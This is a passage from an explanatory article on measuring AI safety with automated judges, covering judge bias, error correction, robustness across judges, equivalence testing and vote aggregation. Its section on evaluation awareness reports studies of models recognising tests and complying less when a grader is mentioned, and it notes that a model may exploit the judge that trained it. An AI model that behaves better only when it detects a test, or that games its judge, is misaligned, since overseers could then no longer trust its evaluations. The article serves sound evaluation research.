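A judge's agreement with people did not predict how much apologies would affect its verdicts. Across the dataset, the judges agreed with the majority human label between 62% and 71% of the time. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement but a 66-point preference for apologies, while Command R Plus, which was barely affected by them, tied for the lowest agreement. If most safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a judge can score well by favoring responses that apologize.

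Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then tried majority-vote panels of judges. One panel used the larger model from each family, and another used the smaller models. The third combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which had done well in the earlier tests or had biases in opposite directions. All three panels agreed with people 70% or 71% of the time, about as often as the best single judge. The third panel was the most robust and much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and response order still affected it.

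A vote cancels the judges' biases only if those biases differ in direction. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B have opposite order biases, but both are biased towards apologies, so together they can outvote Command R Plus. The researchers also chose this panel using results from the same tests, so it may perform worse on new data.

### Judges on the hardest outputs

Validation studies usually test a judge on a mixture of ordinary harmful and harmless responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) examined how well judges do on the outputs that matter in tests of resistance to attack. They used 100 harmful requests, four open models and five ways of prompting them, including simply asking. People rated each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or above as harmful.

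The team labelled 2,370 outputs itself, and outside annotators labelled 4,272. That makes 6,642, as the abstract states, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere in the paper is a slip. The people rated 1,437 outputs as harmful and 5,205 as harmless. (The paper attaches 78% to the harmful group and 22% to the harmless one, which is the wrong way round.)

The researchers then tested four widely used safety judges on 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. The judges' accuracy averaged somewhat over 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an output harmful did not solve the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge gave a random harmful output a higher score than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Averaging the judges' scores did not help much either, and on some kinds of request the judges were almost unanimously wrong.

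These results don't show that judges do no better than chance on an ordinary safety test. Labelling every output would have cost too much, so the human raters saw only those that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up a large share of a normal test. The raters also looked at whether the model complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work in practice. A judge that counts only working instructions as harmful would disagree with them on some outputs while being correct by its own definition.

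False alarms can greatly inflate a result. StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 of the selected outputs, but people agreed about only 22% of them. The inflation grows when an evaluator samples many responses to a request and counts the request as a success for the attacker if the judge flags any of them. With a false-positive rate of 2.5% and 100 independent harmless responses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after they corrected for false alarms.

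Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people confirm as harmful. The company in the example could do the same by having people review only the responses that judge A flagged. They would confirm 180 of 300 in one arm and 180 of 200 in the other, so the ten-point reduction would disappear. This check requires relatively little human review, but it leaves out harmful responses that the judge missed. If the training taught the model to apologise before complying, the judge might flag fewer harmful responses in the trained arm, and reviewing only flagged responses would not reveal this.

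### Correcting the reported rate

A fuller correction needs human labels for responses that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Solving the basic relation for the true rate gives

θ = (p − f)/(t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges. The formula assumes that t is greater than f, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. To estimate t and f, people label a calibration sample of responses that the judge has also labelled.

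For judge A, the corrected rate without the extra stage is (0.30 − 0.15)/(0.9 − 0.15), or 20%. With the extra stage it is (0.20 − 0.025)/(0.9 − 0.025), also 20%. The correction removes the false effect because it uses error rates measured separately in each arm.

If the company measured judge A's errors only on the model without the extra stage and used them to correct both arms, the estimate would move further from the true effect of zero. The corrected rate for the trained model would be (0.20 − 0.15)/0.75, or 6.7%, and the estimated effect would go from −10 to −13.3 points. Pooling calibration samples of equal size and composition from the two arms would give −12.3 points.

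*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same thing in an experiment with real language models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered exam questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether each response was correct. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
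| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected, same error rates for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. The uncorrected comparison had the wrong sign, and applying a shared correction to both models more than doubled the error. Correcting each model separately avoided a confident mistake, but the interval was too wide to be useful. In mathematics, the judge's J did not differ detectably between the two models, yet the shared correction still produced a clear difference where there was almost none, so a company can't justify a shared correction just by failing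 to find a difference in J.

PPI++, the method in the last row, starts from the human labels instead of the judge's. It estimates the true rate as

θ = h + λ(p − p′)

Here h is the share of the calibration sample that people label harmful (or correct, in Fiedler's experiment), p′ is the rate the judge reports on that sample, and p is the rate it reports on the main test. The weight λ depends on how well the judge's labels track the human ones. If the two are unrelated, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. PPI++ did best overall in Fiedler's experiment, but its interval for biology still did not contain the true difference.

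### How many human labels the correction needs

A corrected estimate is less certain than the raw one looks, because it includes the uncertainty in t and f. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance for one arm. With n judged responses and a calibration sample of m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless ones, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ²t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

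Dividing by (t − f)² makes the uncertainty grow quickly as the judge gets worse. In simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 human labels, the usual interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while intervals based on the correction contained it about 95% of the time.

Suppose the company has people label 200 new responses from each arm, and they find 40 harmful responses in each. If judge A's error rates in this sample exactly match its true rates, the corrected effect is zero with a standard error of 4.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the raw effect. The 95% interval runs from −8.5 to +8.5 points, so the company could rule out a ten-point reduction but not a five-point one.

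The company might do better to ignore judge A. Comparing only the human labels for the two sets of 200 responses gives a standard error of 4.0 points, slightly less than that of the corrected estimate. PPI++, which uses both the human labels and the judge's, would reduce the standard error to about 2.8 points if the company chose the weights well.

Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, given the same number of human labels and unlimited judged responses. If 20% of responses are harmful, their formula implies that a judge equally accurate on harmful and harmless responses needs about 89% accuracy. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on a dataset of human preferences between chatbots, though one judge was good enough on an easier dataset. Their method can save labels by concentrating them where the judge's errors add most uncertainty.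 In the example, nearly half of the variance comes from judge A's false-positive rate on the model without the extra stage, so labelling more harmless responses from that model would help most.

When an automated judge reports no failures, correcting for its error rates cannot recover the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions over several turns, describes a batch in which the judge reported a failure rate of 0%. If a judge detects a fifth of failures and raises no false alarms, the correction multiplies its reported rate by five, which still gives zero. The true rate could be zero or much higher, and only independent human labels can put a limit on it.

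The correction also treats the human labels as correct. People disagree about borderline responses, and an apology may sway them too. The company should at least hide from the labellers which arm each response came from and how the judge labelled it. It can also measure the effect of style without human labels by adapting Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's first test. It would rewrite some of the old model's responses in the new model's tone without changing their content, then run judge A on them. If many labels changed, part of the ten-point reduction might come from tone.

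### One defence under six judges

Many developers don't collect human labels and report their results under several automated judges. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, which tests a defence against harmful requests that a user spreads over a conversation. The defence trains a model to assess the user's intent and commit to a decision, such as complying or refusing, before it replies. The researchers trained one version with a simple rule that checks the decision and another with rewards from an automated judge, HarmBench-13B. They used six judges to score both versions and six earlier methods trained on the same data. The judges received only the reply to the user, so they could not rely on the word "refuse" in the model's decision.

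The table shows the percentage of replies that each judge rated safe on CoSafe, a set of 1,400 conversations, with Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model. X-Boundary, one of the earlier methods, changes the model's internal representations.

| Judge | No added defence | X-Boundary | Change (points) | Rule-trained version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 84.9 | 93.6 | +8.7 | 98.4 | +13.5 |
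| gpt-oss-20b | 69.6 | 81.5 | +11.9 | 86.1 | +16.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 42.4 | 68.3 | +25.9 | 73.6 | +31.2 |
| HarmBench-13B | 73.1 | 84.4 | +11.3 | 93.6 | +20.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4 | 93.5 | −3.9 | 100.0 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 90.1 | 82.4 | −7.7 | 99.1 | +9.0 |

The undefended model's safety score ranges from 42.4% to 97.4% depending on the judge, so a safety rate means little unless the judge is named. X-Boundary improves safety according to four judges and reduces it according to the other two. With 1,400 conversations, both reductions are about five or more standard errors from zero, so chance is a poor explanation. Either the judges define harm differently or at least one of them makes different errors on X-Boundary's replies than on the undefended model's. Garbled text might cause such errors. Schwinn and colleagues warn that a related defence trains models to answer unsafe requests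 with meaningless output, which may be especially hard to judge.

The rule-trained version improves safety under all six judges, but the improvement ranges from 2.6 to 31.2 points. Part of that range is due to a ceiling effect, since Llama Guard 3 already rated 97.4% of the undefended model's replies as safe. For Qwen3-8B, the other model tested, the researchers reported separate scores from the five judges other than gpt-5-mini on each of five benchmarks. The rule-trained version had the highest score outright in 22 of the 25 combinations of judge and benchmark.

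The judge-trained version was less consistent on Qwen3-8B, where it fell outside the top two in nine of the 25. Ma and colleagues describe all five of these judges as held out from training, but HarmBench-13B had supplied the rewards for this version. A model trained to satisfy a judge may learn to exploit that judge's errors, in which case the training itself would create differential error. On one benchmark, HarmBench-13B scored the judge-trained version at 97.9% and the rule-trained version at 98.8%, while Qwen3Guard scored them at 74.4% and 90.1%. These scores are consistent with such exploitation but don't prove it, because two judges not used in training also scored the versions almost equally.

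The improvement under six judges is much better evidence for the rule-trained version than any single judge's score. That evidence would be weaker if all six judges recognised the trained model's refusals more reliably than the original model's more varied safe replies. Human labels for a few hundred replies from each model would test this directly.

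## When an effect should have to hold across judges, metrics and models

An effect that appears under six judges is more convincing than one that appears under a single judge. A regulator or customer might therefore accept a safety claim only if every reasonable judge, metric and model supports it. Under this all-must-hold rule, the company's claim in the invented example would fail, because the measured effect of the extra training stage is +1 point under judge C. Whether the rule is fair depends on what agreement across judges, metrics and models can prove.

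### The argument from agreement

Biologists met the same problem with mathematical models. A population model has to leave things out, so a surprising result may come from its simplifications rather than from the biology. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) offers the best-known remedy, which is to analyse a problem with several models that share the biological assumption of interest but simplify everything else in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it is unlikely to be due to any single simplification.

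Levins gives an example of a result that holds across models and one that does not. Three different models all imply that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a wide range of conditions. One has two separate environments, another has a continuous range of them, and the third follows the genetics of a single gene. The second example is a standard growth equation, which implies that populations with a higher natural growth rate have a smaller average size. This result can reverse when a modeller adds deaths from an outside predator, so Levins declines to treat it as a biological fact.

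Automated judges are imperfect too, and the same reasoning suggests checking a safety claim with several of them. The argument has four premises:

1. The specifications estimate the same quantity.
2. Each one is a defensible way to estimate it.
3. Their errors are at least partly independent.
4. The decision depends on the result.

An effect should have to hold across several judges only if they define harm the same way, each can detect a real effect, and their errors are largely independent. A judge that labels responses at random will show no effect for any intervention, so if such judges were allowed, a critic could defeat every claim by adding one to the list. If the judges tend to make the same errors, five may be little better than one.

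The fourth premise determines what the judges need to agree on. If the extra stage is worth adding only when it cuts harmful compliance by at least five points, agreement that there is some reduction isn't enough. Judge A's interval (−13.8 to −6.2) and judge B's (−9.6 to −2.4) both support some reduction, but only judge A's supports the five-point reduction the company needs. Judge B's interval also includes smaller reductions, so it leaves open whether the stage meets the threshold.

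Even when all four premises hold, they show that agreement is valuable, not that a claim must have it. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, shows that adding steps to an argument weakens the support for its conclusion, while adding independent arguments strengthens it. An argument with five steps in a row, each 90% reliable, works only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Three independent arguments for the same conclusion, each 90% reliable, all fail only once in a thousand times (0.1³).

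If a claim must hold under every judge, each added judge is another way for a true claim to fail. In Wimsatt's less strict procedure, researchers look for results that stay the same across independent methods, find where those results stop holding, and try to explain why. On this view, the company must investigate judge C's estimate, but that estimate alone does not refute the claim.

### Agreement that comes from a shared mistake

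In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that agreement among models proves much less than Levins had suggested. *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins 1993) sets out their argument in three cases. If one model in a set is known to be true and every model implies a result, the result must be true. If all the models are known to be false, a result they all imply may still be false. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement doesn't prove the result either. The first case is rare, because every simplified model is false in some respect. According to *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010), Orzack and Sober concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition".

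Levins replied that a model can be partly true. Suppose each model combines a common core, C, with its own simplifications, V₁, V₂ and so on. If C implies the result when combined with every admissible V, then C implies it alone. Modellers who have tried many but not all of the admissible simplifications have some reason to think C is enough. Levins added that only observation can show whether C is true.

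This is a good reply, but it leaves open the problem that matters most for safety tests. Agreement among judges can show that a result does not come from a peculiarity of judge A, but it can't show that anything the judges have in common is sound. In the example, they share the same 1,000 requests, the same single response per request from each model, and perhaps habits acquired from similar training data.

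Wimsatt describes a case in which shared assumptions misled a field. Group selection is natural selection between groups rather than individuals. The biologist Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it, and nearly all predicted that it would seldom matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection could overpower opposing individual selection. Wade identified five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so prejudice doesn't explain the pattern. Wimsatt blames common habits of simplification that nobody had noticed.

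Measurements can also share a mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, which they had seen with light and electron microscopes and after several chemical treatments. Stegenga and Menon (2017) recount in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that the evidence relied on a shared technique for preparing the samples, and that most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact.

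Stegenga and Menon also work out how much independent agreement supports a claim. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a judge would report a significant reduction 80% of the time if the extra training worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. The second figure is well above 5% because the judge may misread a change in style. A report of a significant reduction then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise a 50% belief in the claim to 80%. If two judges both report one, and their reports are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, the ratios multiply to 16 and the belief rises to 94%. But if one judge is a copy of the other, the ratio stays at 4 and the belief at 80%.

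Using different kinds of evidence does not guarantee this independence. Stegenga and Menon imagine a detective with a list of suspects, half of them from La Jolla. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the others. A blond hair at the scene alone makes it more likely that the murderer is from La Jolla, as does type A blood alone. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together reduce the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, but something similar could happen in a safety test. A fall in flagged responses and a shift towards short replies might each suggest more refusals, but together suggest that the judge was reacting to length.

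Philosophers disagree about whether mathematical models can be independent in the sense that robustness analysis requires. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, answered critics who said that models rarely are. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, then argued that the kind of independence assumed in Kuorikoski and colleagues' earlier work is not feasible. A later defence of the method, *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, concedes that models that agree violate this condition and that their shared result can be false, but maintains that the agreement is useful. Evaluators of AI systems are in a better position than these modellers because people can label some of the actual responses that the judges label and check whether the judges make mistakes on the same responses.

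### What a failed check means

A claim that fails under another measurement choice is doubtful, unless there is a good reason to dismiss that measurement. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the measurement. The study gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests in their original form and in four other framings, such as one that mentioned a grader, and tested whether each framing changed each model's compliance. A keyword search found one significant effect among the 140 comparisons, while an AI judge found 21. Requiring both methods to agree would eliminate at least 20 of the judge's 21 findings.

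Keyword searches are a crude way to detect refusals, so it would be reasonable not to require this check. Nayan and colleagues also ran a control with identical harmless prompts, and the measured rates differed by 0.14 points on average. Random variation is therefore unlikely to explain the larger effects found with the judge. The control doesn't show whether the judge labelled the harmful responses correctly; checking that would take human labels.

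A claim that fails under another condition of use becomes narrower. If the extra training works in English but not in Chinese, the company can still claim that it works in English. Only a claim that the training works for every user requires it to work in every language. The same applies to models, because the same change can raise sycophancy in some and lower it in others, as Gringras found.

Metrics that measure different goods can move in opposite directions without contradicting each other. If harmful compliance falls and over-refusal rises, agreement among judges won't remove the trade-off, and the company has to decide how many needless refusals it will accept. Once it has set a limit, it can make a combined claim, for example that the training reduces harmful compliance and raises over-refusal by less than two points. An all-must-hold rule is right for that claim, because a model that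 meets only one of the conditions is not what the company promised.

### Four rules and their power

An evaluator can require every specification to support a claim, require support from at least r of k specifications, use the median result, or choose one primary analysis in advance and treat the others as checks. These rules differ greatly in power, the probability of detecting a real effect.

Suppose five independent tests each have a power of 0.8. The probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The probability that at least four succeed is 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵, or 74%. The table compares the rules, assuming one-sided tests at the 5% level. A false acceptance means concluding that a given number of effects are real when fewer are. The last column uses a stricter threshold for each test, which keeps the false acceptance rate at or below 5%.

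| Rule | Power | Highest false acceptance rate | Power after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five tests succeed | 33% | 5% | 33% |
| At least four succeed | 74% | 9.8% | 53% |
| At least three succeed | 94% | 14.3% | 75% |
| One pre-chosen test succeeds | 80% | 5% | 80% |

The third row also describes a median rule, since the median of five p-values is below 0.05 exactly when at least three of them are.

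If the tests were perfectly correlated, they would all succeed or all fail, and requiring all five to succeed would have the same 80% power as a single test. Requiring all five therefore loses the most power when the tests are independent, which is also when their agreement is most informative. Evaluators can partly avoid this tradeoff by having several judges label the same responses. Chance differences in those responses then affect all the judges in much the same way, so requiring the judges to agree loses less power. If the judges have different systematic biases, their agreement is still good evidence against bias.

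### Why only some rules need a correction

Researchers who run many tests usually have to make each one stricter. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate and no effect is real, at least one will succeed 23% of the time. Stricter tests are therefore needed when one success is enough to accept a claim, but not when every test has to succeed.

Statisticians call the all-must-hold procedure an intersection-union test. Its null hypothesis is that at least one of the effects is absent. Suppose the effect is absent under judge C. The evaluator can then wrongly accept the claim only if C's test gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time. Requiring A and B to succeed as well cannot raise that rate. This holds however closely the tests are related. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, contrast this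 with the union-intersection method, in which the individual tests must be stricter.

A company that tries twenty safety interventions and announces the successful ones still needs to correct for multiple testing across the twenty interventions, though not across the judges of each one. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) gives conditions under which researchers can search many groups of related tests in this way while limiting the expected share of false discoveries.

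Requiring at least r of k successes falls between the two extremes. The null hypothesis, called the partial conjunction null, is that fewer than r of the effects are real, which means that at least k − r + 1 are absent (*A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies*, 2025). If the rule requires four successes out of five, two effects could be absent while the other three are so large that their tests always succeed. A false positive on either absent effect would then satisfy the rule, and with independent tests the probability of this is 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%. Dividing the 5% threshold by k − r + 1 corrects for this, so each test in this example has to reach 2.5%. When r equals k, the divisor is 1, so the all-must-hold rule needs no correction.

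*Admissibility in Partial Conjunction Testing* (Wang and Owen, 2015) describes a more general method developed by Yoav Benjamini and Ruth Heller. The analyst sorts the p-values, ignores the r − 1 smallest, and combines the rest with any valid formula for testing whether at least one effect is real. This prevents one extreme result from supporting the claim by itself. In Wang and Owen's example, five tests have p-values of 10⁻²⁰⁰, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A conventional meta-analysis would find overwhelming evidence of an effect, although four tests show nothing and the extreme result could come from a technical fault.

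The method can also give results that look odd. When testing whether at least four of five effects are real, it treats four p-values of 0.048 as slightly stronger evidence than three of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and one of 0.049. Wang and Owen explain that the method measures how many effects are real, not how large they are, and that near-certainty about three effects is little evidence for a fourth.

In the invented example, the one-sided p-values for a reduction in harmful compliance are about 0.0000001 for judge A, 0.0005 for judge B and 0.75 for judge C. The all-must-hold rule uses the largest, 0.75, so the claim fails. To test whether at least two effects are real, the company ignores judge A's p-value and doubles judge B's, since two effects could be absent. This gives 0.001, so the claim passes a two-of-three rule. The median estimate is −6, with an error bar close to judge B's as long as B's estimate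 stays in the middle. If the company chose one judge in advance for its primary analysis, the claim passes with A or B and fails with C.

Passing the two-of-three test shows only that at least two of the judges would also flag fewer responses from the trained model in a larger sample. Like the joint test of a specification curve, it does not rule out systematic error by the judges.

The number of successes also means something different for judges than for conditions of use. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) applies partial conjunction tests to the number of datasets on which one language system is better than another. That number is meaningful because a system can be better on four datasets and worse on a fifth. But under a given definition of harm, the extra training has only one effect on the company's 2,000 responses, so it can't work for two judges and fail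 for a third. Counting judges is a way to tolerate a faulty judge, but a poor one if the two that agree share a fault.

For measurement choices, the best of these rules is usually to have one primary judge and use the others as checks. This holds only if someone with no stake in the result chose the primary judge before the test, and people have validated it on labelled responses from both versions of the model. The rule keeps the power of a single test, and the checks still reveal problems that need an explanation. For conditions of use, a report is more helpful if it gives the number of settings that show an improvement and names the ones that don't, because an intervention that works in four languages out of five may not help speakers of the fifth.

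### Showing that a change did no harm

A test that finds no significant difference may simply have been too small, yet companies often cite such tests to claim that a safety measure has no side effects. Suppose a company sends 100 harmless requests to each version of its chatbot, and the old version refuses 5 while the new one refuses 9. The increase of 4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +11, so it is not significant, but needless refusals may have nearly doubled. A company that wanted to report no side effects could reliably get a non-significant result by testing very few requests.

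In an equivalence test, the evaluator chooses a margin before seeing the data, the largest difference too small to matter. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin, rather than that there is no difference. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against an increase as large as the margin and one against an equally large decrease. Both tests must reject their null hypotheses, so this is an intersection-union test and needs no correction for multiple testing. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin gives the same answer. If only an increase would be harmful, the test against an increase is enough.

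Suppose the company sets a margin of two points and tests 1,000 harmless requests with each version. The old version refuses 50 and the new one refuses 60, an increase of 1 point with a standard error of 1.02 points. The increase is not statistically significant, but the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to +2.7, so the company has not shown that the increase is below two points. It would need about 2,800 requests per version to show this at the same refusal rates. With 10,000 per version, the interval would run from 0.5 to 1.5, and the increase would be both statistically significant and smaller than the margin. Two of the scaffolds that Gringras tested likewise had average effects that differed significantly from zero but passed an equivalence test.

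Describing Judge C's result for harmful compliance as "no detectable effect" also makes it sound more neutral than it is. The 90% interval runs from about −1.5 to +3.5, which, taken at face value, rules out a two-point improvement but not a two-point deterioration.

The answer depends heavily on the margin, which can't be derived from statistics alone. Lindley (1998), in *Decision Analysis and Bioequivalence Trials*, makes this objection to tests of whether two versions of a drug have the same effect. He argues that declaring them equivalent is a decision and not purely an inference, and that weighing costs and benefits can give a seriously different answer from a significance test. For the chatbot, two points means one extra needless refusal for every fifty harmless requests. Whether that is small depends on what the users need and how much harm the training prevents. The company should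 at least explain its margin in those terms and fix it before the test, since it could otherwise choose a margin to fit its result.

### Five related judges against human experts

Suppose five judges built on the same language model all find that the extra training reduced harmful compliance. Several human experts then read a sample of responses from both versions, without knowing which was which, and find no reduction. A simple vote would favour the judges if there were fewer than five experts.

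The likelihood ratios give a better answer. Suppose the odds start even, each judge's report has a ratio of 4 in favour of the claim, as before, and the experts' finding is ten times as likely if the training did not work. Five independent judges would have a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024, and dividing by 10 for the experts' finding leaves odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of the claim. If the five judges make exactly the same errors, their combined ratio is only 4, so the odds are 4 to 10 and the probability that the training worked is 29%.

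Real judges probably lie between these extremes. But even judges from different model families share some errors, such as the preference for apologies that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found, and judges built on the same model may share more.

The experts could also be mistaken. They may have read too few responses to detect a moderate reduction, or followed guidelines that define harm differently. Even if they are right that the judges share a weakness, the claim may still be true. In 1944, Oswald Avery and two colleagues presented six kinds of evidence that DNA is the substance that transforms one type of bacteria into another. Stegenga and Menon recount critics' objection that all six relied on the same purification method, which could have left traces of protein. Avery's conclusion was correct even though this objection was sound.

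A shared weakness removes support for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The company should therefore ask the experts to read the responses on which they and the judges disagree and explain why each one is or isn't harmful. Their reasons should show whether the judges made mistakes or the experts used a different definition of harm.

### When the model recognises the test

A result can be misleading even when all the judges, metrics and statistical methods agree and are correct about the responses, because the model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. Evaluators call a model's ability to distinguish the two evaluation awareness.

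In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed each model 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about whether each transcript came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did better than its predecessors.

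These scores also depend on measurement choices. Questions that worked well with one model could do little better than chance with another. In a separate experiment, 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts depended on which model had written them. Li and colleagues chose questions separately for each model and partly corrected for which model had written the transcript. They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models think about this unprompted or act on it.

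Nayan and colleagues provide some evidence about behaviour from 35 smaller open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original harmful requests. When the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the response, compliance fell to 13.2%, which fits the worry that models behave better when they detect that they are being checked. But compliance was even lower, at 12.2%, when the prompt described the situation as real. Models may become more cautious whenever a prompt draws attention to the stakes, whether or not they treat it as a test.

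Some apparent recognition of tests may also be a reaction to format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, another 2026 study, found that all six models it examined had internal activity that distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts. But when Nayan and colleagues separated the format of prompts from their purpose, several models that had seemed good at spotting tests did no better than chance. A reaction to format can still distort an evaluation, because a model that is more careful with anything that looks like a benchmark question will do better in tests than in use, even if it doesn't recognize them as tests.

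Nayan and colleagues regard benchmark scores as upper limits on how safely a model will behave in use. Scores could also understate a model's safety. Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it recognises that its actions have no real consequences.

For a claim about an intervention, the main question is whether the two versions of the model differ in how often they recognise a test. Suppose both versions would comply with 20% of harmful requests in ordinary use. The old version never notices that it is being tested, while the new one notices half the time and then refuses everything. A perfect judge would report 20% compliance for the old version and 10% for the new one, and every other perfect judge would confirm this false ten-point reduction. If both versions noticed half the time and then refused everything, a real fall from 20% to 10% would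 appear as a fall from 10% to 5%. Like judge error, recognition can create a false effect or shrink a real one, but relabelling the responses can't correct it.

Training can plausibly change recognition. Within the model families that Nayan and colleagues studied, versions trained to follow instructions scored 0.05 to 0.17 higher on AUROC than those without that training. A single safety-training stage is a much smaller change, so its effect may be negligible. The company could check by applying Li and colleagues' method to its own test with both versions of its model. Similar scores would be encouraging but not conclusive, because the method assumes that models answer the questions honestly.

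More benchmarks of the same kind would add little, since a model that recognises one may recognise them all. The company needs evidence with a different weakness. It could rewrite the harmful requests to resemble its users' messages and place them in realistic conversations, or it could release the new version to a random half of its users and compare samples of real conversations. Real conversations contain few harmful requests, and reading them raises privacy problems, so the estimate would be much less precise than one from 1,000 test prompts. But the model would have no test to recognise, so a reduction that also appeared there would be stronger evidence than agreement from five more judges.

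## How to combine evaluators who disagree

A company that does not want one contrary judge to defeat its claim can try to combine the judges' labels on single responses, the effects it estimates from those labels, or the probabilities that experts assign to the claim. These need different methods, because judges who often disagree about single responses can still agree about an effect. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which studies multilingual safety training, used a main judge that counted even partly compliant answers as harmful. Its labels agreed only moderately with those of two other judges. Yet the training reduced attack success according to all three, by 8.4 to 13.7 points for the main judge and 6.5 to 17.0 for the others.

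In the invented example, the company could take a majority vote on each of the 2,000 responses and then compare the two arms. The result might well differ from −5, the average of the three judges' estimates.

### Majority votes

The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. Under his jury theorem, a majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently. Three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2), and nine produce one 98% of the time. If each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the majority less accurate.

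Judges are independent here if, among responses with the same true label, one judge's mistake does not make another's more likely. Combining nine copies of a judge that is right 80% of the time still gives the right answer only 80% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel's vote would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. It was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On three other datasets, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points, although identifying that model required knowing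 the right answers.

### Estimating labels and error rates together

A majority vote gives a careless judge as much say as a careful one. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights judges by their apparent accuracy without needing any correct labels. For harmful and harmless responses, it works like this:

1. Take the majority label of each response as a provisional truth.
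2. Compare each judge's labels with the provisional ones to estimate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates, along with the overall share of harmful responses.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each response is harmful.
4. Replace the provisional labels with these probabilities, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 responses from the model without the extra stage are harmful. Judge A has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.15, judge B has 0.8 and 0.1, and judge C has 0.5 and 0.025. (These rates reproduce the 30%, 24% and 12% in the original table.) If A and B flag a response and C passes it, the odds that it is harmful are

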